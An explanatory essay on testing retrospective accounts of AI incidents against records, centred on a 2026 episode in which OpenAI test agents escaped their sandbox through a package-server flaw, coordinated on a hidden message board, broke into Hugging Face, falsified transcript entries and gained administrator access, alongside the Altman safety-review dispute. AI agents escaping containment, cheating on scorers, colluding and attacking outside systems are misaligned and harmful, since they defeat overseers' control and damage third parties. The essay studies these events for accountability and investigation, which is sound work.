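# How far to trust later accounts of AI incidents and safety decisions

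## Accounts, records and why they come to differ

When an AI system causes harm, or a laboratory makes a safety decision that people later dispute, the public usually learns of it from accounts written afterwards. These include companies' reports on their own failures, testimony from former employees, and news stories based on interviews. They often differ from records made at the time, such as computer logs, emails, minutes and text messages. This matters because other laboratories, regulators and the public draw lessons from the accounts and seldom see the records. Testing an account means comparing it with whatever records exist and establishing who knew what, and on which day. In AI cases, the company under scrutiny tends to hold most of the records, and a single incident can leave a record of many thousands of machine actions to read.

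Two episodes at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have left unusually many accounts and records to compare.

### The Hugging Face incident and the safety-review dispute

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, on models with reduced safeguards inside an isolated computing environment. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) reached the internet from 8 July through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone there knew whose agents they were. OpenAI's staff made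 the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) admitted it the next day in a first statement, which it updated on 28 and 29 July. Hugging Face published a reconstruction with times to the minute on 27 July, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, built an outside chronology from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI published a shorter post alongside its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI-safety research organisations, published a separate report the same day.

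The older dispute concerns what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues about safety reviews in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board (DSB) that reviewed models before release. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, whose account *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* condenses, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4; Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the DSB's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation relayed by Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo against Altman, part of which covered the DSB and a newer model, GPT-4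 Turbo. The board dismissed Altman that November and reinstated him within days. Toner repeated her charges in public in 2024. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, replied that a review had found that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, as Gupta reported in *Entrepreneur*. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, later gave sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025. In a recording played in court in May 2026, Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, but Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict did not resolve the dispute over safety reviews.

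### Terms

A contemporaneous record is a document, message or log entry made when the event happened or very soon after. One example is a text exchange from Altman's brief removal in 2023, which Fortune (2026) describes among the trial's exhibits. Altman asked Murati how things were going, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad". A retrospective account is a description composed later by someone who knows how things turned out. Murati's testimony about the same period is retrospective because she gave it knowing that Altman had returned within days, which she could not have known when she sent the text.

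An incident report, or post-mortem, is an organisation's published write-up of what went wrong, such as Hugging Face's notice of 16 July. It is still a retrospective account, no matter how many records it quotes.

A log is a record of events that a computer system writes automatically as it runs. Hugging Face worked from a log of the attacker's actions with more than 17,000 entries. A transcript records the inputs, outputs and actions of one AI run and, if the developer kept it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Courts use "transcript" to mean the verbatim record of a witness's answers. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. A log could record that the note appeared. The transcript extract in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also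 includes the agent's reasoning, in which it considered such a note and added "but likely no".

Provenance is where a record came from, who made it and who has handled it since. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified that most, perhaps all, of the many screenshots in his memo had come from Murati. A reader who didn't know this might take them for many independent pieces of evidence.

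Whether a document counts as contemporaneous depends on the event. Sutskever's memo is a contemporaneous record of what he believed in autumn 2023. The memo also covers Altman's departure years earlier from the start-up investor Y Combinator, but that part is a retrospective account, which Sutskever heard from Murati, who had heard it from a colleague.

### Five causes of divergence

Most differences between an account and the record have five causes: new evidence, faulty memory, knowledge of the outcome, legal or commercial interest, and shortening for readers. A difference does not prove dishonesty. Of the five causes, only new evidence regularly makes an account more accurate. Knowing the outcome helps investigators find facts but makes them worse at judging people. Shortening makes an account easier to use but usually less precise.

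In a notice on 16 July, Hugging Face's staff wrote that they did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody can download. OpenAI answered the question in a statement on 21 July. By the end of the month, Hugging Face's engineers had recovered about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to an extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The later documents are better evidence of what happened, but the notice of 16 July is still the best public evidence of what Hugging Face knew that day, so it is worth keeping a copy.

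Recollections change with time and retelling, as memory experiments show. Almost two years after the memo, Sutskever testified that it was "most likely" the director Adam D'Angelo who had asked him to write it, and shortly afterwards that it was either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together. He also recalled that his fellow directors had been much more open than he was to a merger with Anthropic, a rival laboratory. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly rejected that recollection. The two could disagree without either of them lying. Sutskever also often said "I don't remember", which is a more useful answer than a confident guess.

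Knowing the outcome changes an account even when every fact in it is correct, because it affects which facts the writer includes. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert about one part of the research network scanning others for open connections. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The technical report lists this alert under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident", a heading nobody could have given it on 27 June. To judge the responders fairly, a reader would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident, and would have to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it more foreseeable than it was. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have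 led to an earlier response.

The same knowledge can also be useful. After the incident, OpenAI's researchers tuned their monitoring tools to the kinds of behaviour the investigation had found and ran them over older training data. They found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the incident. Without the incident, they might not have known what to search for.

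Self-interest is harder to demonstrate, because outsiders can see the wording but have to guess at the motive. OpenAI's first statement described the break-in at Hugging Face and added that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The technical report gives a less flattering sequence. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and nothing yet suggested that the two were connected. OpenAI learned of the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. The earlier sentence may have been meant to serve the company's image, or someone may have written it in a hurry. OpenAI was still investigating on 23 July, when its president, Greg Brockman, cited the investigation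 to dodge journalists' questions, Fortune (2026) reported.

Critics have interests too. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. His lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but he did so while asking an expert witness to assume certain facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A reader who sees the claim in a headline may mistake it for a finding. Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. These interests don't make anyone's statement false, but knowing about them helps a reader decide which omissions to look for. Legal exposure can even make a witness more careful, since lying under oath is a crime.

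Shortening an account can distort it in small ways that are easy to miss. According to the technical report, OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about one of the flaws on 6 July. Willison's chronology lists the notification under 4 July, and the timeline in OpenAI's own shorter post lists it under 8 July. Both timelines group several days of repair work under a single date, which matters only when a reader needs to know exactly when JFrog learned of the flaw. Shortening can also remove hedges. Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the person who suggested the Anthropic merger. In the deposition, he said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, but he recalled that she had been the most supportive.

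### True, complete, and faithful to what people knew

An account can be true and still be incomplete or fail to show what people knew at the time, but readers tend to ask only whether it is true.

The sixteen-entry timeline in OpenAI's shorter post skips from 26 June to 4 July, leaving out the alert of 27 June. Even if every entry is accurate, a reader who relied on the timeline would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no warning in June.

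An example for the last question is the sentence "On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about an intrusion that OpenAI's own agents had carried out." It is true on the technical report's evidence, but it wrongly suggests that OpenAI was admitting responsibility, or at least had suspicions. OpenAI wrote as a customer of Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and found evidence of its own involvement only on 20 July. An account can avoid this by giving two dates, one for the event and one for when a particular person learned of it.

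The reverse also happens. A lawyer asked Sutskever whether Altman had supported or opposed sending GPT-4 Turbo through the DSB. Sutskever answered that "back then, I thought I knew it" from what someone else had told him, but he now realised he had not known. He also said he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. His memo is therefore weak evidence of Altman's position on the review, but good evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023 and of the information the independent directors had before they dismissed Altman.

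### The order of the work

A sensible first step is to compare the successive published versions of an account and note what changed, which anyone can do from public material. The next is to check whether the logs and transcripts behind the account are complete, whether anyone has altered them, and whether an AI system wrote the summary that people are relying on. This last check already matters in practice, because Hugging Face used a language model to analyse its attacker's log.

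Emails, memos and minutes come next, ranked by how close their writers were to the decision. Memories are best left until the documents are in order, because a vivid story affects how a reader interprets everything that follows. Sometimes, though, memories are almost the only evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that two weeks into the Musk trial no decisive document had appeared, and that the judge said the case came down to whom the jurors would believe. If an investigator has already done some of this work, a reader needs to know what access the company allowed and on what terms. The reader can then work out who knew what and when, and keep the evidence in a form that later readers can check.

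## Comparing the published versions of an account

A company usually publishes more than one account of an incident. It may post a short notice, add updates, answer journalists, give a conference talk and release a long report weeks later. Anyone comparing these versions should first collect them all. They should also collect long quotations that others copied at the time, because these sometimes preserve wording the company has since replaced.

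The next step is to date each version. Web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine store timestamped copies of public pages. If Monday's copy has the old wording and Thursday's has the new one, the company changed the text between those two captures. Other records can sometimes narrow that range. Hugging Face keeps its blog in a public repository on GitHub, a site for hosting code and text, so anyone can look up the date of an edit and see which lines were removed and added. The machine-readable feed for Willison's (2026) blog gives each post's publication and update times to the second. News sites often give less detail. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) went online at 11:55 on 29 July and was updated at 13:21, but those times don't show what the editors changed.

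A text-comparison program, or diff tool, marks every word that differs between two texts. It works well for two copies of the same page, but it is little use when a company follows a short statement with a long report, because almost every word differs. The reader then has to compare the two claim by claim, checking dates, numbers, names, and hedges such as "may" and "suggest".

Each difference then needs an explanation. A change reflects new evidence if the writer learned something after publishing the earlier version. It corrects an error if the writer already had the right information but misstated it. A softened claim rests on the same evidence but expresses less confidence. A change of scope means the new sentence covers a different period, system or group, so both sentences can be true. A silent edit can also belong to any of the other classes, because the term describes how someone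 made the change, not why. Outsiders often can't tell what the writer knew at the time, and in those cases they should leave the class open.

### The accounts of the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face wrote its notice of 16 July from its own systems and the attacker's log. OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the events from OpenAI's side. OpenAI left the body of that statement unchanged and added dated updates above it on 28 and 29 July, whereas Hugging Face edited the text of its 27 July reconstruction at least twice. OpenAI's Black Hat talk traced the events back to May. OpenAI's post and technical report of 26 August appeared alongside the outside investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

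These accounts depend on one another more than they may seem to. Breached.company, a security site that reviewed the mistakes in its own July coverage, counts four "independent accounts" that corroborate each other. But Hugging Face cites OpenAI's statement for how the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, so its agreement with OpenAI on that point adds very little. OpenAI also wrote on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and the METR and Redwood work informed OpenAI's own report.

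Readers can check parts of the two earliest texts for silent edits without an archive, because Willison (2026) quoted long passages from both on 22 July in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Those passages match the current pages. Willison did not quote OpenAI's sentence saying that its security team discovered the activity internally, so confirming that the sentence was there from the start would take an archive capture.

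OpenAI's page also has an undated paragraph above the updates that promises a technical report "in the coming weeks". OpenAI gave Fortune almost the same wording on 24 July, while executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, but without a timeline. It presumably added the paragraph that day or later. The addition is harmless, but a reader who trusted the date at the top of the page would think OpenAI had promised a full report from the beginning.

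The main changes between versions were these.

| Point | Earlier version | Later version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One figure, about four and a half days, in early summaries | About four and a half days overall, about two and a half inside Hugging Face | Corrected error |
| Number of agents | Hugging Face, 27 July: "an autonomous AI agent" | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August: about 1,200 on a message board, about 700 in the attack | New evidence |
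| Answer keys | Hugging Face, 27 July: challenge solutions in five datasets | Hugging Face, 30 July: five datasets with an apparent connection to the challenges | Softened claim |
| Motive | OpenAI, 21 July: finding a solution for ExploitGym | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August: mainly finding out how the scorer worked | New evidence |
| Third parties | OpenAI, 21 July: an unnamed software vendor | OpenAI, 26 August: JFrog, Modal and an "Organization 1" | New evidence, with one name withheld |
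| Unreleased model | OpenAI, 21 July: "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 26 August: "comparable in scale" to it | Changed scope |

### Duration and the number of agents

The actions Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, just under four and a half days. The agents spent the first two of those days elsewhere. Breached.company dates the first confirmed reading of files inside Hugging Face to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, which leaves a little under two and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) links to the edit in which Hugging Face corrected its wording on this point. An extract on the forum Tildes, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives two and a half days but still has the older wording about challenge solutions, which suggests that Hugging Face corrected the duration first.

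Press reports muddled the two figures. The Decoder reported that all of the roughly 17,600 actions took place within two and a half days. According to noze's daily counts from the reconstruction, 3,779 of the actions took place on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, so more than a quarter of the total came before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. The Washington Examiner reported that one of the agents was in those systems for two and a half days before carrying out the 17,600 actions. A reader who saw only these articles might conclude that Hugging Face kept changing its account, which is a good reason to check a surprising number on the company's own page.

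The number of agents changed for a different reason. Hugging Face reported one agent because it saw one campaign, mostly through logs it had recovered from the outside machine that the agents used to launch their attack. The Washington Examiner reported two agents, apparently because OpenAI had mentioned two models. Wijk and colleagues had messages and transcripts from OpenAI's side. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, that roughly 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. A headline could accurately use any of the last three numbers if it made clear which agents were being counted.

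### Answer keys and motive

On 3 August, Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quoted the summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction. Several paragraphs of his copy also appear in the Tildes extract, with only two phrases different. The older copy describes the customer content that the agents reached as "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions", held in five datasets (CyberGym is a related test). The newer copy describes it as five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions. Dubach traces the new wording to an edit of 30 July.

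The five datasets are the same in both copies, and the newer copy only describes their contents with less certainty, so this looks like a softened claim. The change matters because the older wording implies that the agents obtained the answers, while the newer wording leaves open whether the files contained any.

The motive is harder to settle. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that "all evidence" suggested the models were intent on finding a solution for ExploitGym. By 26 August OpenAI had learned that most of the agents already had the flag, the string of text a model must submit to prove it has broken into its target. The agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer,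 not to steal answer keys.

In its post of the same day, OpenAI explains the agents' worries about the scorer at length, but it also calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. These statements may be compatible, since 700 agents need not have had one purpose, but the August accounts don't clearly agree on the motive. Hugging Face introduced the broader claim, that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, with the words "We believe", and every revision has kept that claim.

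### Third parties, and changes that nobody announced

The second phrase that differs between the Tildes and Schneier copies describes who hosted the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) used as the launchpad. In the older copy, it was on "a third-party provider's infrastructure", while in the newer one, "a user of" the provider hosted it. The edit moves responsibility from the provider to one of its customers. According to Dubach, Hugging Face also clarified on 30 July that ExploitGym's maintainers did not help run OpenAI's test.

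The provider was Modal, a cloud computing company. Fortune (2026) credits Reuters with first reporting, on 28 July, that the agents had reached Modal's systems. OpenAI updated its page the same day to disclose that its models had used four accounts on four outside services, without naming the services. In its August technical report, OpenAI names Modal and quotes Modal's assurance that the attack had not compromised its platform, but identifies another service only as "Organization 1". The section on third parties describes these two cases and doesn't mention the count of four again, so an outsider can't match the services counted in July to those described in August.

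Some of OpenAI's statements are true only if read narrowly. On 28 July it wrote that no models planned for upcoming release "were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". In August it added that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to a package server inside OpenAI. The two statements are consistent because the first was only about Hugging Face, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover the whole affair. The description of the unreleased model in the table also needs a narrow reading. "Comparable in scale" refers to size, so OpenAI did not withdraw its earlier claim that the model was more capable.

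Careful writers can also narrow the scope when they summarize. Greenblatt (2026), in a short post about the outside investigation, gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined as in scope for the incident. In the full report, the investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, and the incident itself starts on 7 July. Someone who read only the post wouldn't learn that the investigation also covered earlier warning activity.

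Comparing claims by hand also reveals a change that a diff tool would miss. According to the statement of 21 July, the models broke into the package server, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August technical report, an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox, tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got out by exploiting the package server. OpenAI adds that the agents' later movement through its internal network played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. This looks like a corrected error, but OpenAI doesn't mention the earlier description in the passages on the escape. It never edited the July text, so this isn't a silent edit, but anyone who reads the July page today will still find the superseded route.

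The Black Hat talk needs separate treatment because many people know it through Willison's notes. The notes list OpenAI's first enquiry to Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report dates it to the 17th. The speaker may have given a different date, or Willison may have grouped the enquiry with Hugging Face's notice of the 16th. The video of the talk is public, so readers can check which date the speaker gave.

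### A one-day correction and rewritten policies

Anthropic made a small and unusually clear correction in November 2025. On the 13th it published a blog post about a spying campaign in which, it believed, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the hacking. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The next day it added a dated note that quoted the wrong phrase and corrected it to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure was hundreds of times too high, and it had supported the claim that human hackers could not have matched the speed. The correction did not affect the rest of the account.

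Edits to safety policies call for a different test from edits to incident reports. A more accurate incident report can replace a less accurate one because both describe something that has already happened. A policy is a promise, so readers should judge what a company did against the version that applied at the time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises as its models become more capable. Its ASL-3 security standard covers protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded from the standard any threat from employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote the report on the Hugging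 Face attack, noticed the change in the policy's text and publicised it the day after the release. He objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. This was not strictly a silent edit, because the new version had a number and a date. Comparing the texts can't establish whether the change was a sensible clarification or a retreat.

A dated notice can also leave out the important change. In January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and said the aim was to make them clearer and more readable. Two days later, The Intercept reported that an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses had disappeared. In both cases outsiders caught the change because they compared the new policy with the old one instead of relying on the company's description.

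Sometimes the old text stays online unchanged and a later document reinterprets it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a post about its approach to safety. The dispute was over how cautious OpenAI had been, and with what justification, when it launched its GPT-2 model in 2019. Comparing the 2025 post with what OpenAI published in 2019 would help more here than finding an archived copy of the post.

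### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator when the operator refused permission to strike. News outlets around the world ran the story at the start of June.

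The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. On 2 June the society amended its write-up to report that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society kept the original passage alongside the correction, so visitors to the page could see both. That was good practice, but most people had come across the story elsewhere, and the first version kept circulating as an account of a real test.

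A reader who finds a striking claim in an article or a talk can check it by tracing it back to the original page and looking for a correction published after the article. For the drone story, this would have taken a few minutes.

### Does revision make an account less reliable?

An account that has been corrected can be more reliable than one that has not. Each correction shows that the author published something wrong, but the number of corrections also depends on how much detail the account contains and how hard its author keeps looking for errors. Hugging Face corrected a minute-by-minute reconstruction of the attack within days. Its much shorter notice of 16 July is a less reliable guide to the attack but has not been revised. The notice still describes the attacker's model as "not known" and refers in the same sentence to "tens of thousands" of actions and a log of about 17,000 events.

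Dubach argues that dated changes to the public accounts were not a failure, but that silent changes would have been. This seems right, but dating a revision doesn't show that the earlier version was honest. A sceptic could argue more strongly from the direction of the corrections than from their number. Most of OpenAI's revisions made the incident look more serious. They moved the start back from July to May and added more agents, outside services and missed warnings. If the early errors had been random, one might expect more of the revisions to make the incident look less serious.

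Later accounts of an incident tend to report more damage even when everyone is honest, because investigators keep finding further damage and seldom rule out what they found earlier. This pattern alone therefore can't show whether the company withheld information. It would help to know whether the company already had the information when it published the earlier version. The count of 1,200 agents came out of weeks of analysis, which is enough to explain its absence from the statement of 21 July. But in late May an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Somebody at the company therefore knew about these before the July statement, though the people who wrote it may not have.

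Treating every revision as a sign of guilt would also give companies a reason to publish less or to leave their mistakes uncorrected. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish this much detail.

### What archives miss

An archive holds only what its software happened to collect. Companies often fix a page in its first hours, when an archive may not yet have captured it; the Washington Examiner's update came 86 minutes after publication. Pages behind a login or a paywall may never enter an archive, and site owners can ask an archive to remove captures. A company can also replace a PDF with a new file at the same address, and an archive that collected the file only once will not show the change.

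Captures can also be incomplete. A text copy of OpenAI's August post preserves the captions of its charts on cheating and unauthorised messages, but not the plotted values. Several reader comments on Hugging Face's notice survive only as markers for hidden comments. Talks and emailed statements leave no web page to capture unless someone posts them, and OpenAI's statement of 24 July reached the public through reporters.

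Changes made to drafts are even harder to trace. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially as OpenAI gave them fuller data on two return visits. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a joint project. They learned only on the last visit that it was part of an agent's name. The public knows about this mistake because they chose to mention it in a footnote.

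## Checking whether logs and transcripts are complete and unaltered

Comparing published versions can show that a company changed its account, but not which version is right. Finding that out usually requires the logs and transcripts behind the account. These can have gaps, wrong times and false entries, and somebody decides which of them to hand over, but people still tend to trust them more than prose because a machine produced them.

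Four checks catch most of these problems. The first is to ask how the records were selected, since a search for signs of an attack will mostly return transcripts of attacks. The second is to estimate what share of the relevant events the records include. The third is to compare recorded times with an independent clock, especially if someone worked them out afterwards. The fourth is to list everyone who could have changed the records before the investigators got their copy, which in AI cases may include the AI system itself.

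Outsiders can seldom run these checks because they don't have the data, but they can judge the results if the investigators publish enough detail. Wijk and colleagues published that detail for the Hugging Face incident, and their data had some weakness on all four counts.

### How the records were selected

The investigators worked from the agents' message board and from transcripts of individual agents. OpenAI's copy of the part of Artifactory that contained the board had about 20 million entries. The investigators analysed the roughly 1.2 million that began with "zz", the prefix agents used to mark their messages.

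The investigators also looked at the excluded 94% of entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Judging from a random sample, they believed that over 90% of those entries came from agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The selection therefore suits a study of what the agents told one another, but a count of cheating based on it would be far too low.

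About 87% of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split up to fit the board's length limit. Only about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but not what share of agents took part, because the search leaves out agents that didn't. They may also omit agents that attacked using methods nobody had thought to search for.

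On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This search did not depend on whether an agent had attacked anyone, so the investigators could use it to estimate how many agents had. The two sets of transcripts overlapped and together contained about 1,300.

The broader search still leaves out agents that never found the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that reached the board were already looking for ways to cheat, often because their own task was impossible. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how likely OpenAI's agents in general were to attack another company.

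### Estimating coverage from a sample

To find out how much of the activity their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action that had posted 93 of the messages. For six more, they identified the agent or a script it had written, but not the action. They could not trace the last one.

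The appendix that reports this has a small error. Its table lists seven messages in the middle group instead of six, so the rows add up to 101. The calculation below uses the figures from the text (93, six and one), which correctly add up to 100.

The share found in a sample of 100 can differ from the true share by chance. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples. For the 93 messages, the lower limit is the true share at which a result of 93 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the share at which a result of 93 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If only the lower limit matters, it can be calculated with 5% in place of 2.5%, which makes it slightly higher.

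| Result | Messages out of 100 | 95% interval | 95% lower bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action found | 93 | 86.1% to 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Agent found, with or without the action | 99 | 94.6% to just under 100% | 95.3% |
| Hypothetical perfect result | 100 | 96.4% to 100% | 97.0% |

The last row is easy to check by hand. If the true share is *p*, the chance of tracing all 100 messages is *p*¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.970. Even if all 100 messages had been traced, the transcripts could still have been missing whoever wrote 3% of the messages.

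Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity in the period. Their best estimate of 99% supports this, but the lower bound is only just above 95%, so the sample alone can't establish the "well over". They also believed the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity. That agrees with the 93 exact matches, although the true figure could be several points lower. If the slip in the table means the correct count was 92, the interval moves down by about a point, to 84.8–96.5%.

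The two percentages differ because many transcripts are incomplete. Three of the sampled messages were dated after the relevant transcript ended, one of them by about three and a half hours. Two came from a single agent whose container, the isolated environment it ran in, had crashed and reverted to an earlier state. That agent's later reasoning mentions finding messages it had apparently written but did not remember sending. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that such resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Their initial estimate was 7.5%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it, so readers cannot check whether the change was justified.

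The same technique had already shown that the keyword search used for the first set of transcripts missed most of the attack on Hugging Face. During the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages, judged that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of them. The 95% interval for that proportion is very wide, from about 4% to 48%, but it suggested that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI searched harder and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, it estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

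The sample came from one board, so it can only measure coverage of that board's messages. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through an outside file-sharing service. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory, which the investigators thought plausible but did not check carefully. If the figure was exactly 95%, and 93% of the board's messages can be traced to an exact action, then about 88% of that communication is both on the board and traceable. Counting messages also gives more weight to agents that posted more, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting would not affect the estimate.

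The records have another gap from before the main attack began. On 6 July OpenAI replaced its Artifactory server while fixing the flaw that agents had exploited in June, and it says this erased every message then on the server. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI attested that they were not missing any critical steps from the days in between. This may well be right, but the investigators could not check it against the erased messages.

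### Checking reconstructed times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the missing times, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as in a web server's reply, and spaced the steps evenly between each pair of consecutive moments.

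If an agent saw the clock at 10:00 on step 200 and at 10:10 on step 300, the method assigns 10:05 to step 250. But if step 210 was a download that took eight minutes, step 250 happened closer to 10:09. The method works well only when the agent sees the clock often.

The investigators measured the error by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times come in clusters and most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

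They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when an agent had seen the clock, and the investigators' times for these matched OpenAI's to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. By the calculation used above for 100 messages, ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of only about 74% on the share of such estimates that are this accurate. None of the ten came from the beginning or end of a transcript, where the investigators expected the largest errors.

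The reconstructed times are therefore accurate enough to show that agents found the message board on 8 July and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. They are much less useful for deciding which of two agents did something first. At least three agents seemed to have falsified entries in their transcripts before the agent whose method the others copied, but Wijk and colleagues say that inaccurate time estimates may have created this impression. One of these falsifications appeared to predate the message board, and they think its estimated time is wrong.

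### Who could have changed the records

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory by 13 July and, according to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran it by 19 July. They may therefore have been able to edit or delete their own messages for several days before the copy.

The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts by agents to change the board. They found some attempts but no successes, and judged it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any way that mattered. However, their transcripts ended on 13 July, so they could not check the period when the agents had the most access. This gap is somewhat less worrying because the investigators saw little reason for the agents to delete messages.

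Comparing the two sources in the other direction could also reveal deletions. If a transcript shows a successful post that isn't on the board, the post has been removed. The investigators built a list of messages from the transcripts for a different purpose. It contained about 110,000 messages, while they had counted about 70,000 messages and files on the board. They thought most of the excess was messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and that some was double counting. That is plausible, but deleted messages would also add to the excess, so the total can't rule out deletion. Someone would have to check whether each missing post had originally succeeded.

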